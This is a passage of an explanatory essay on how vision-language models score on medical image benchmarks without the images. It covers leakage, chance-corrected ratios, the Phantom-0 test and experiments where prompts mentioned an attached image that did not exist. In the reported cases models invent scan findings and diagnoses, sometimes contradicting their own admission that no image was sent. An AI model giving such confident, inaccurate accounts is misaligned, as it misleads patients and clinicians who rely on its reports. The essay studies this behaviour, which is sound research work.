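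The models in the text-only test also hadn't trained on the new dataset, so they couldn't learn which answers are common in it. In the training images of the lungs, the most common label is airspace opacity, a hazy or white area, and 50 of the benchmark's 193 lung images have this label. A model that had learned to give this answer to every question about lung disease would be right about 26% of the time. A fairer test for cues would train a blind baseline on the training questions before testing it on the benchmark, as Wang and colleagues did with their guessers.

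### Leaked test items

One way to separate leakage from answer cues is to have the same people write new questions in the same style. A text-only score that comes from cues should stay about the same on the new questions, while one that comes from leakage should drop.

When the training data is available, researchers can search it for test items. To find exact copies, they compute a hash of each item, a short code that is always the same for the same input. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so they first standardise things like spacing and capital letters. To find near copies, they look for long runs of shared words, or turn each image and question into an embedding and inspect the closest pairs by hand. Similarity alone doesn't prove that an item was copied, because the X-rays of two healthy people can look very much alike.

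Developers rarely publish the training data of leading models, so outsiders rely on indirect tests. One is to compare a model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ends. Lower accuracy on the newer cases suggests leakage, if those cases aren't harder. Another is to give the model the first half of a case and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, the case was almost certainly in its training data. A failure proves little, because a model can learn a diagnosis without memorizing the text.

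Public case archives are especially prone to leakage. The *JAMA* and *NEJM* quizzes are online, where developers collect much of their training text, and other websites and textbooks may discuss the same cases together with their answers. A detailed history also makes a case easy to recognise. Few published cases involve a 62-year-old woman with exactly those symptoms a month after a head injury, so a model could recall the diagnosis even from a reworded question. Wang and colleagues list this risk and recommend searching for public copies, but they didn't measure in their audit how much of the text-only score comes from leakage.

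Wang and colleagues trained a second guesser on questions and options without images, and it scored 87.78% on AMBOSS, where chance is about 17%. It is hard to tell whether leakage explains this score. They had removed all exact copies of the test items from the guesser's training data, but reworded copies may have remained, and the underlying Qwen model's earlier training data may have included some of the items. The AMBOSS histories may also be informative enough to produce this score without leakage.

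Splitting a collection by study can also put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose the developers of the collection behind ReXVQA had chosen their 140,000 training studies at random from all 170,000. If a patient had two studies and one was in the test set, the other would have about an 82% chance of being in the training set. If the patient had three studies, the chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set would be about 97%.

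An enlarged heart or a pacemaker usually looks much the same from one visit to the next, so a model could recognise the patient and repeat the earlier label. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set. This requires reliable patient identifiers, which figures taken from journals don't have. It is also hard when developers combine public collections that give the same patient different identifiers.

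### Clinical histories as legitimate evidence

One objection to text-only controls is that a high text-only score shows that the models know medicine, since doctors use the clinical history too. A radiologist who knows about a recent head injury will look for different things, and a model that ignored the history would be worse at diagnosis. In the six collections, adding the question text to the image and options raised average accuracy by almost 19 points.

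That is a good defence of the models, but it doesn't show that the score measures image reading. If the history is enough to identify the disease, a model that can't read the image gets the same credit as one that can. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each item separately, because the same history could be appropriate in a diagnosis exam but a shortcut in an exam on reading scans.

Exam histories also differ from those in a clinic. The author of an exam question knows the diagnosis and can choose details that fit it, whereas a doctor hears the history before anyone knows the diagnosis, along with much that turns out to be irrelevant. A model that does well on exam histories may get less help from real ones.

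Models can also infer too much from a patient's history. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini correctly diagnosed a liver cyst caused by a tapeworm. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, it switched to an amoebic abscess. Its explanation was that the patient probably came from a region where these are common, though the case didn't mention travel or country of origin. The researchers chose this example because the effect was clear. Across 302 items that already contained social details, removing or neutralising those details changed each model family's average accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

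Deleting histories would make the questions less like medical practice. Question writers can instead keep the history and choose wrong options that fit it as well as the correct answer does. For the woman with the head injury, they could replace the tumour and the infection with other conditions that an injury can cause and that produce the same symptoms. A model would then need the history to narrow down the possible conditions and the scan to choose between them.

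## Scoring well on medical image questions without the image

The MedQA-MM audit ran its text-only controls on openly available models. The leading commercial models know more medicine, so they should get even more out of a question's text. Two research groups have run image-removed tests on these commercial models, giving them medical image questions with and without the images.

### Journal quizzes without the pictures

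In the Microsoft Research study *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used case quizzes from *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more pictures, such as a scan, a skin photograph or a microscope slide. After removing questions that triggered content filters, they were left with 743 from *NEJM* and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Clinicians also helped them identify 175 *NEJM* questions that need the picture. Some of these ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and list five diseases.

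The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It leaves out a sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly with and without pictures.

| Model | *NEJM*, with / without | *JAMA*, with / without | 175 picture questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 / 67.56 | 86.59 / 82.91 | 66.28 / 37.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 / 65.01 | 84.84 / 74.93 | 67.43 / 37.14 |
| o3 | 80.89 / 67.03 | 84.75 / 82.65 | 61.71 / 37.71 |
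| o4-mini | 75.91 / 66.49 | 80.46 / 78.44 | 58.86 / 33.71 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 / 37.28 | 69.94 / 68.89 | 46.29 / 3.43 |

Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 13 points on *NEJM* but by less than four on *JAMA*. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions can be solved from the text. A model's *JAMA* score is therefore very weak evidence of its ability to read images, even though every question includes an image.

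The results on the 175 picture questions are more surprising. GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing the pictures, whereas random guessing would get about 35 right and almost never as many as 66. The clinicians had checked that the text held no clues, so either the options contain clues that doctors don't notice, or some of the questions were in the model's training data.

GPT-4o scored 3.43%, but it usually replied that it couldn't see the image, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. Refusals may also explain part of its 30-point fall on the full *NEJM* set, which was the largest of any model, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o relies on pictures more than GPT-5 does.

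### Changing the options and the pictures

Gu and colleagues then altered the 175 questions to find out what the models were using to answer. When they shuffled the answer options, accuracy without images fell from 37.71% to 32.00% for GPT-5, by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 6 points for o3, but didn't change for o4-mini. Gu and colleagues infer that models rely partly on where the answer appears among the options.

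That inference is weak, because the scores fell by just 7 to 11 questions out of 175. With the pictures, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by 8 questions, which Gu and colleagues accept may be random variation, so the falls may be random too. GPT-5's answers weren't stable, though. On one question without its picture, it chose Paget disease before the shuffle and Chiari malformation, the correct answer, afterward.

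Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The researchers swapped one to four of them for options from unrelated questions and kept the correct answer. These are GPT-5's scores.

| Wrong options replaced | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.71% | 66.28% |
| One | 33.14% | 69.71% |
| Two | 29.24% | 73.71% |
| Three | 24.27% | 86.29% |
| All four | 20.00% | 90.86% |

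Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly the level of chance, even though the correct option was still there. The clue therefore can't have been in that option alone and must have been in the combination of the five options. The correct disease may tend to be the one that the others resemble, since question writers look for plausible alternatives to it. Or the full set of options may be distinctive enough for a model to recognise a question it has seen before. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because replacing the other options removes both clues.

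The right-hand column is, I think, easy to overlook, and it is the best evidence in the study that GPT-5 uses pictures.

When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5 scored 20% from the text alone, the same as guessing, and 91% with the picture. The improvement shows that it used the picture, though this may not have required much skill, since a photograph of a rash is enough to rule out a brain tumour. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the published pictures in training.

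In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" so that the models could decline to answer. Accuracy without pictures rose from 38% to 43% for GPT-5, from 37% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 34% to 42% for o4-mini, but fell by 3 points for o3. If GPT-5 had never chosen "Unknown" and had spread its answers over the other four options in the same proportions as before, it would have scored about 45%, close to its actual 43%. So the models seem mostly to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

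For the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depend closely on the picture. They replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 was right 83.33% of the time with the original pictures and 51.67% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.83% to 47.50%, while GPT-4o rose from 36.67% to 41.67%.

Gu and colleagues take the drops in score as a sign that models have memorised links between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the pictures. The scores also show that the models often followed the new picture. If GPT-5 had kept its old answers, it would still have given the original answer 83% of the time, so it could have matched the new one at most 17% of the time.

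Some of the errors look like a failure to use the picture. When a picture of porphyria replaced one of dermatomyositis, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis. The new pictures themselves may have caused other errors. For a question whose original answer was Chiari malformation, the new picture was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered "Paget disease". The researchers found the new pictures through Google's image search and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that some may be harder to read than the originals.

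They also asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from *NEJM* and VQA-RAD, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used it.

Gu and colleagues combine the five scored tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret. One part of the formula deducts points when accuracy falls when images are removed, so a model that never used images would lose no points there. Another part deducts points for beating chance without images, which would penalise the same model.

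### Four models on six benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with the images removed. Three of their six benchmarks are medical. VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 exam-style medical questions. The other three, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, cover general subjects and videos.

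A model's mirage score on a benchmark is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with images. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 984 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images, or 49.2%. With images it scored 65.9%, so its mirage score is 75%. Each model's mirage score, averaged over the six benchmarks, was between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

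Earlier attempts to remove questions that can be answered without the image haven't solved the problem. MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, yet three models still got between 45% and 50% of the remaining questions right without images.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model-benchmark pair, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their published counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points.

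Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset, even though the name gives no information about any particular image. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the style of these benchmarks, and perhaps some of their questions, from public data. Alternatively, naming the dataset may have made the model more willing to pick an answer. All the prompts in the main experiment also named the dataset, so the mirage scores include any benefit from this.

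### The text-only chest X-ray model

Asadi and colleagues got the top score on ReXVQA with a text-only model, a version of Qwen2.5 with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 questions in ReXVQA's training set, without the X-rays. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

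On the held-out test questions, it beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. MedGemma, the best model in Pal and colleagues' evaluation, had scored 83.24% on the benchmark's 41,007 private test questions.

The human figure comes from three residents, doctors still training in the specialty, in Pal and colleagues' study. It is a modest standard, since experienced chest radiologists might have done better. The two residents below the best scored 65.66% and 69.70%, and the three averaged 71%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points because the study used only 200 cases.

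They might not have done much better, though, because agreeing with the answer key takes more than reading the X-ray correctly. The questions follow radiologists' reports, which mention only some of the findings absent from an X-ray. In an early sample of 120 questions, reviewers found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, most often when the question asked which finding was absent. Pal and colleagues then revised their method, and a later check of 300 questions found only two errors. Even so, a model trained on 100,000 of these questions can learn which findings the reports usually rule out, which a resident can't learn from looking at the X-ray.

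The scores of other models suggest that questions about absent findings are easier to guess. On these questions, Eagle2, a general-purpose vision-language model, scored 86.3%, slightly above MedGemma's 85.0%. On questions about which finding is present, Eagle2 scored 53.8% and MedGemma 85.2%. If both kinds of question depended equally on reading the X-ray, Eagle2 would probably have done worse than MedGemma on both.

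Pal and colleagues had put each question through seven automatic checks, including checks for formatting, medical accuracy and whether an internet search could answer it. None tested whether a model could answer the question without the X-ray.

The result is a serious problem for ReXVQA, but it reveals much less about the other models. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, whereas Pal and colleagues tested MedGemma and the others as their developers had released them. MedGemma may have reached 83% mostly by reading X-rays, while the text-only model scored higher by learning patterns in the benchmark. Training two copies of one vision-language model on the same questions, one with the X-rays and one without, would be more informative. The difference between their scores would show how much the X-rays add once a model has learned the style of the test.

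### From the scores to "the models do not see"

Some readers have drawn a much broader conclusion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, takes Asadi and colleagues' results as support for the view that today's models lack visual understanding. He infers that jobs such as architect or film editor are probably safe until developers find entirely new techniques. He doesn't set out the steps, but the argument seems to go like this:

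- Models answer most image questions correctly without the images.
- A model that can answer a question without the image doesn't use the image when it has one.
- So the models' scores on image questions come from text, and the models do not see.

How strongly the scores support the claim that models answer "most" questions this way depends on how one counts. The mirage score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. Suppose half the questions on a yes-or-no test have the answer "yes", and a model scores 75% with images and 50% without. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the text contributed nothing. Yet the model's mirage score is 67%, which suggests that two thirds of its ability needed no image.

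A fairer ratio subtracts chance first. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is accuracy without images, *A*<sub>1</sub> is accuracy with images and *c* is the accuracy of random guessing, the chance-corrected ratio is

(A<sub>0</sub> − c) / (A<sub>1</sub> − c).

In the yes-or-no example, this is (50 − 50) / (75 − 50), or zero. To see why the formula works, suppose a model reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy *A* is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the *k* without images by the *k* with images gives the chance-corrected ratio.

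The correction makes a considerable difference to the published results. All the questions in this table have five options, so chance is 20%.

| Questions | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM*, full set | GPT-5 | 67.6% | 80.9% | 84% | 78% |
| *NEJM*, 175 picture questions | GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% | 57% | 38% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
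| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected figures are lower but still well above zero, so chance explains only part of the effect. Chance matters most for VQA-RAD, because Asadi and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions from it. They suggest that medical benchmarks have high mirage scores partly because medicine depends so much on statistics. For VQA-RAD, a simpler reason is that a model can get half the questions right by guessing. The clinicians in Gu and colleagues' study rated VQA-RAD as dependent on the images.

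If 60% of the answers are "yes", *c* in the corrected ratio should be 60%, because a model that always says "yes" reaches that accuracy without any medical knowledge. The ratio is also unstable when accuracy with images is close to chance, and it becomes negative for a model that refuses to answer. It is best to report the ratio alongside the accuracies with and without images.

### Answers given under instruction

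The models in these tests were also told to answer, and a medical student given the same instructions without the image would guess too. For MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, Asadi and colleagues used prompts that included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer" and referred to an image, whether or not there was one. For VQA-RAD, the only permitted replies to a yes-or-no question were "Yes" and "No". Gu and colleagues asked for only the chosen option.

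The case against the benchmarks still holds, because a test meant to measure image reading shouldn't reward guesses so well, whatever the reason for guessing. But a score obtained under this instruction isn't evidence that a model would fail to mention a missing image if it were free to do so. GPT-4o mostly mentioned it despite the instruction. For the other models, the "Unknown" option is better evidence, because they could have chosen it while following the instruction and seem to have done so rarely.

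### Images that are present but not needed

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a model doesn't use the image if it can answer well without it. A doctor may be fairly sure of a diagnosis from the patient's history and still look at the scan, which may settle the diagnosis.

A model could have a high mirage score even if it could answer as many questions from the images alone as from the text alone. Suppose it can answer 60% of the questions from either one, and that success with one is independent of success with the other. If we ignore lucky guesses, a model given both text and images fails only on the questions it can't answer from either, which make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the total, so it scores 84%. Its mirage score is 60/84, or 71%, which is within the range that Asadi and colleagues report as their models' average. Adding the images raises its score by only 24 points,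 even though it would score 60% with the images alone.

A model could also do the opposite, ignoring the image whenever the text suggests an answer and using it only when the text doesn't help. Its scores with and without images could match those of the model in the example. Image-removed tests can't distinguish the two, because when a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, they don't show whether it used the image when it was available.

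The models do use images some of the time. GPT-5 answered a net 99 more *NEJM* questions correctly with the pictures than without them, and a net 42 more on *JAMA*. The experiments with replaced options and pictures also suggest that the models use images. Asadi and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstate the models' demonstrated visual ability, but they don't support Marcus's broader conclusion that the models lack that ability.

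### Newer models

Another objection is that the tested models are out of date. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newest models that Asadi and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

This hardly matters for the benchmarks, because a question that a 2025 model could answer from its text can still be answered that way. Models with more medical knowledge should be able to answer more questions without the image. Accuracy on *JAMA* without images rose from 69% with GPT-4o to 83% with GPT-5.

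The objection is stronger when applied to how well models use images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM with images and 11 points lower without them. On MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro, it also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and lower without them. The newer model may rely more on images, or it may be worse at guessing when they are missing. Either way, one model's mirage score is a poor predictor of its successor's.

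Some tests of 2026 models measure how well they read images, but not how well they do without them. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE-C, which gave 200 cases to 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis and could answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. Since the models always had the images, the result can't show how much of the 758 depended on them. Running the same cases without the images would show how many points the models could earn from the text, and how often they would answer "I don't know".

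## Diagnosing images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether models mention a missing image when the prompt doesn't tell them to pick an answer. They asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one. It wrote a report in the format radiologists use, describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart, and concluded, "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected."

### What counts as a mirage

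Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for a confident description of, or answer about, an image that the model never received. A *hallucination* is a false detail about an image that the model did receive, such as a fracture in an X-ray of intact ribs. In a mirage, the model has invented every visual detail, including any that happen to fit the patient.

A model produces a mirage when it claims to see something in an image that isn't there. If it says that it can't see an X-ray but that pneumonia would be the most likely cause of the symptoms, it is openly guessing, which isn't a mirage. Nor is it a mirage if the model answers the earlier question about the left renal vein openly from the text and its knowledge of anatomy. The same answer would be a mirage if the model claimed to see the connection in the missing image.

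A mirage can therefore be right or wrong. If the patient's lungs were clear, GPT-5's report would be correct but still a mirage. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows how easily a model can be correct without the image. When the researchers removed the X-rays from questions about whether a finding was present, Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers. It answered "yes" only 1.6% of the time, and "no" is correct whenever the finding is absent. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions without an image.

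### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that don't exist, to measure how often models produce mirages. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and brain scans to birds, paintings and licence plates. The researchers sent each question with no image and no other instructions. They added "Answer based on the image" only where a question could also be read as a general one, such as "What phase is the moon in?"

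GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. Every model tested had an average rate above 60%, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Many of the replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a crowd and gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When the researchers asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the right details for that tissue. A reader who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to doubt it.

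The judge's test was looser than the definition of a mirage because it didn't check whether a reply described an image. It could count a reply that gave only general information or refused for some other reason, and it could miss a detailed description of an imaginary scan that included one cautious remark. The rates are approximate for this reason, but the examples show that the behaviour is real.

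Small changes to the prompt made the models much more likely to answer as if they had received an image. Adding "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", a common kind of instruction in tests of these models, raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. Adding a line that listed one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through a programming interface, but the attachment line removed most of that advantage.

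The false attachment line could also appear in real use, though one could object that the researchers were misleading the models with it. Software that sends images to a model may add such a line automatically, and the line would still be there if the image got lost on the way.

OpenAI's own tests gave very different rates. OpenAI (2025) removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and reported the results in GPT-5's system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did so 9% of the time, after training that rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't do a task. Phantom-0 uses different questions and a different judge, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither test's figure for GPT-5 can be taken as its general mirage rate.

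GPT-5.2 at first seemed more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) traces this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this rule can't mention that the image is missing.

### The skew towards serious disease

Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. Each prompt stated that an image was attached, but none was.

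"Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were considerably more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, a melanoma diagnosis could send a healthy person for urgent tests.

Whether the model exaggerates disease depends on the comparison. Doctors usually order a pathology slide because they already suspect disease, so a model that named the most common diagnosis for such slides would often name a disease. This doesn't explain the moles well, since the great majority are harmless. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model answers about the image most likely to go with the question, and that people mostly collect images that show something noteworthy.

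The 200 repeats show a strong skew for one model and one way of asking, but not all mirages share it. GPT-5's sample report was normal, and Mistral-Small-4-119B nearly always answered that a finding was absent. A request for a "final diagnosis" invites the name of a disease, whereas "no" is a safe answer to a question about one finding.

### Silent removal and an instruction to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, so the prompt still refers to an image. Their guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason.

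GPT-5.1 was less accurate when instructed to guess than when the image was silently removed on all three benchmarks tested (MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro). Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23 and the instruction to guess in five, with two ties. If the two prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about once in a thousand times, so the difference is probably real.

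Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons conservatively from the contents of the question. Otherwise, it responds as though it had the image and makes up a plausible one, using hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use in the first mode.

A simpler explanation is that a model told it is only guessing might reason for less time or settle for a safe option. The guessing prompt also requires a written reason and contradicts itself, first instructing the model to use the provided image and then stating that there isn't one. Any of these differences could lower accuracy even if the model has no separate mode of operation.

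To separate the explanations, researchers could tell the model that the image is missing but ask for the same effort and form of answer as when they remove the image without saying so. If accuracy recovered, caution and effort would explain the drop. If it didn't, the statement that the image is missing would itself seem to affect accuracy.

A second test would use new questions by different writers, which wouldn't contain the old benchmark's hidden patterns. If silent removal works better because it lets the model use those patterns, its advantage should shrink on the new questions. If the instruction to guess makes the model less thorough, the gap should remain on any questions that take some reasoning to answer from the text.

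Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the two modes from the models' answers and didn't observe them directly. Their practical warning holds under either explanation. A developer who screens questions by telling a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image, and removing the image without telling the model catches more of them.

### Diagnoses that change with age, sex and race

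In *Hearsay* (July 2026), Vohra tested whether a few words about the patient change the diagnosis. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe and diagnose a "chest X ray", "brain MRI" or "skin mole" without attaching any image. The prompt told the models that there was one attachment, as in Asadi and colleagues' repeated requests.

Each prompt had 13 versions. Twelve included a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," covering every combination of two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three descriptions of race (white, Black and brown). The thirteenth did not describe the patient. Running each version 100 times on each of three models, for three types of image, took 11,700 calls.

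The table shows some of the results. Each percentage is the share of 100 replies that gave the most common diagnosis, and a dash means the model never gave a diagnosis.

| Image and stated patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no patient stated | – | Pneumonia, 7% | Normal, 6% |
| Chest X-ray, Black man of 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | – |
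| Chest X-ray, white man of 65 | – | COPD, 41% | Normal, 1% |
| Brain MRI, white woman of 32 | – | Multiple sclerosis, 72% | Multiple sclerosis, 1% |
| Skin mole, no patient stated | – | Harmless mole, 16% | Harmless mole, 2% |
| Skin mole, white man of 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% | – |
| Skin mole, Black man of 65 | – | Seborrheic keratosis, 58% | – |

(Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, COPD is a chronic lung disease, and seborrheic keratosis is a harmless growth.)

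GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses in all 36 combinations of image and stated patient, while Claude did so in only six. Gemini gave none in most combinations, and its highest rate was about 6%, for the chest X-ray with no patient stated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 in separate tests on health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing.

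The invented diagnoses partly follow real differences in disease rates between groups. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra therefore doesn't claim to distinguish prejudice in the training data from knowledge of how common diseases are. But real disease rates can't justify the 94%, because most moles on white men of 65 aren't melanomas. One of Claude's replies named sarcoidosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern", although it had no X-ray in which to see a pattern.

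Claude's melanoma result also depended on the word "mole." Claude nearly always diagnosed melanoma when the prompt mentioned a 65-year-old white man's "skin mole," but it declined all 100 times when Vohra changed this to "skin lesion." The same change made little difference to GPT-5.4, which diagnosed seborrheic keratosis for a 65-year-old brown woman in 62% of replies about a mole and 65% of replies about a lesion. Testing only one wording would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often Claude invents a melanoma for this man.

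Other changes of wording mattered much less. Vohra measured the distance between two sets of replies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where *P* and *Q* are the shares of each diagnosis in the two sets, *M* is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of *p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*m*) over all the possible results. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no result in common. Going from no stated patient, where Claude always declined, to the white man of 65, where it declined 6% of the time, gives 0.83. Three rewordings of the prompt for this man differed from one another by at most 0.08. So the stated patient had a much larger effect than ordinary rephrasing, even though one particular noun could cancel it.

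Vohra also found contradictions within the replies. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present, and they could leave the diagnosis empty. Claude gave 94 diagnoses for the older white man, and for 62 of them it acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing. The diagnosis field still contained entries such as "suspicious pigmented lesion concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy." Claude also marked the image as present in all 100 replies.

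The rate therefore depends on which part of the reply you read. Someone auditing the reasoning would find 32 mirages in 100 replies, while a hospital program that stored only the diagnosis field would record 94 diagnoses. GPT-5.2's strict output rules can't explain this case, because Claude was allowed to leave the field empty.

The three models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Claude ran without extended reasoning, because Anthropic's software switches it off when the model is required to fill in a form, while the other two used a medium reasoning setting. Gemini's near-zero rates still show that a model can decline almost every time under a prompt that misleads other models. They also contrast with Gemini 3 Pro's results on a similar prompt, although Vohra's form asks whether an image is present, which may have helped the newer model notice that none was.

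### Inside two open models

All these experiments measure only what models write. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal activations of two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes its input.

The researchers tested whether a model that has an image sometimes answers as if it didn't. The reply alone can't show this, so they ran every question with and without the image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing.

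The two groups might differ in topic, and a classifier could pick up on that instead. To control for this, the researchers had a language model reword each question four times, and kept the questions for which one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the reply was mirage-like. As a check, they trained another classifier on only the words of the replies. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

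| Benchmark | Ovis, activations | Ovis, reply text | Qwen, activations | Qwen, reply text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probes predicted the label from the activations better than the text classifier did from the replies. The difference was clear on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD but only slight in some other cases. Because the classifier was given only the replies, this check doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting how the question was worded.

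Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. These scores may be high only because the probe detected refusals. The label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and the activations from that run include those from writing the refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from *textual biases*, using the question and ignoring any image. In the other, it forms a *spurious image*, an internal representation of visual content that isn't there, and answers from that. They suggest that VQA-RAD mirages are mostly of the second kind, because its questions are short and give the model little to reason from. A language model judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies need the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro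 and 50% for MedXpertQA.

They also measured how much a question's text helps Ovis find the right answer *a*\*:

PHI = log p(a\* | question) − log p(a\* | "What is the answer?").

The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, 0.30 for MedXpertQA and −0.41 for VQA-RAD. On average, then, the VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less likely than a prompt with no content did, which suggests that Ovis was not reasoning well from their text.

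One of the researchers' results counts against a simple version of this division between two kinds of mirage. If mixing the two kinds makes mirages harder to detect, probes trained only on questions that seem to need the image should do better, but they did not on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. The researchers respond that the questions that need an image may differ between people and models.

They call the distinction between the two kinds a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. Nobody has found a picture inside the models, and getting the same answer with and without an image doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. A stronger test would alter the activations the probe relies on and check whether the model then starts to report that an image is missing.

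### When an upload fails

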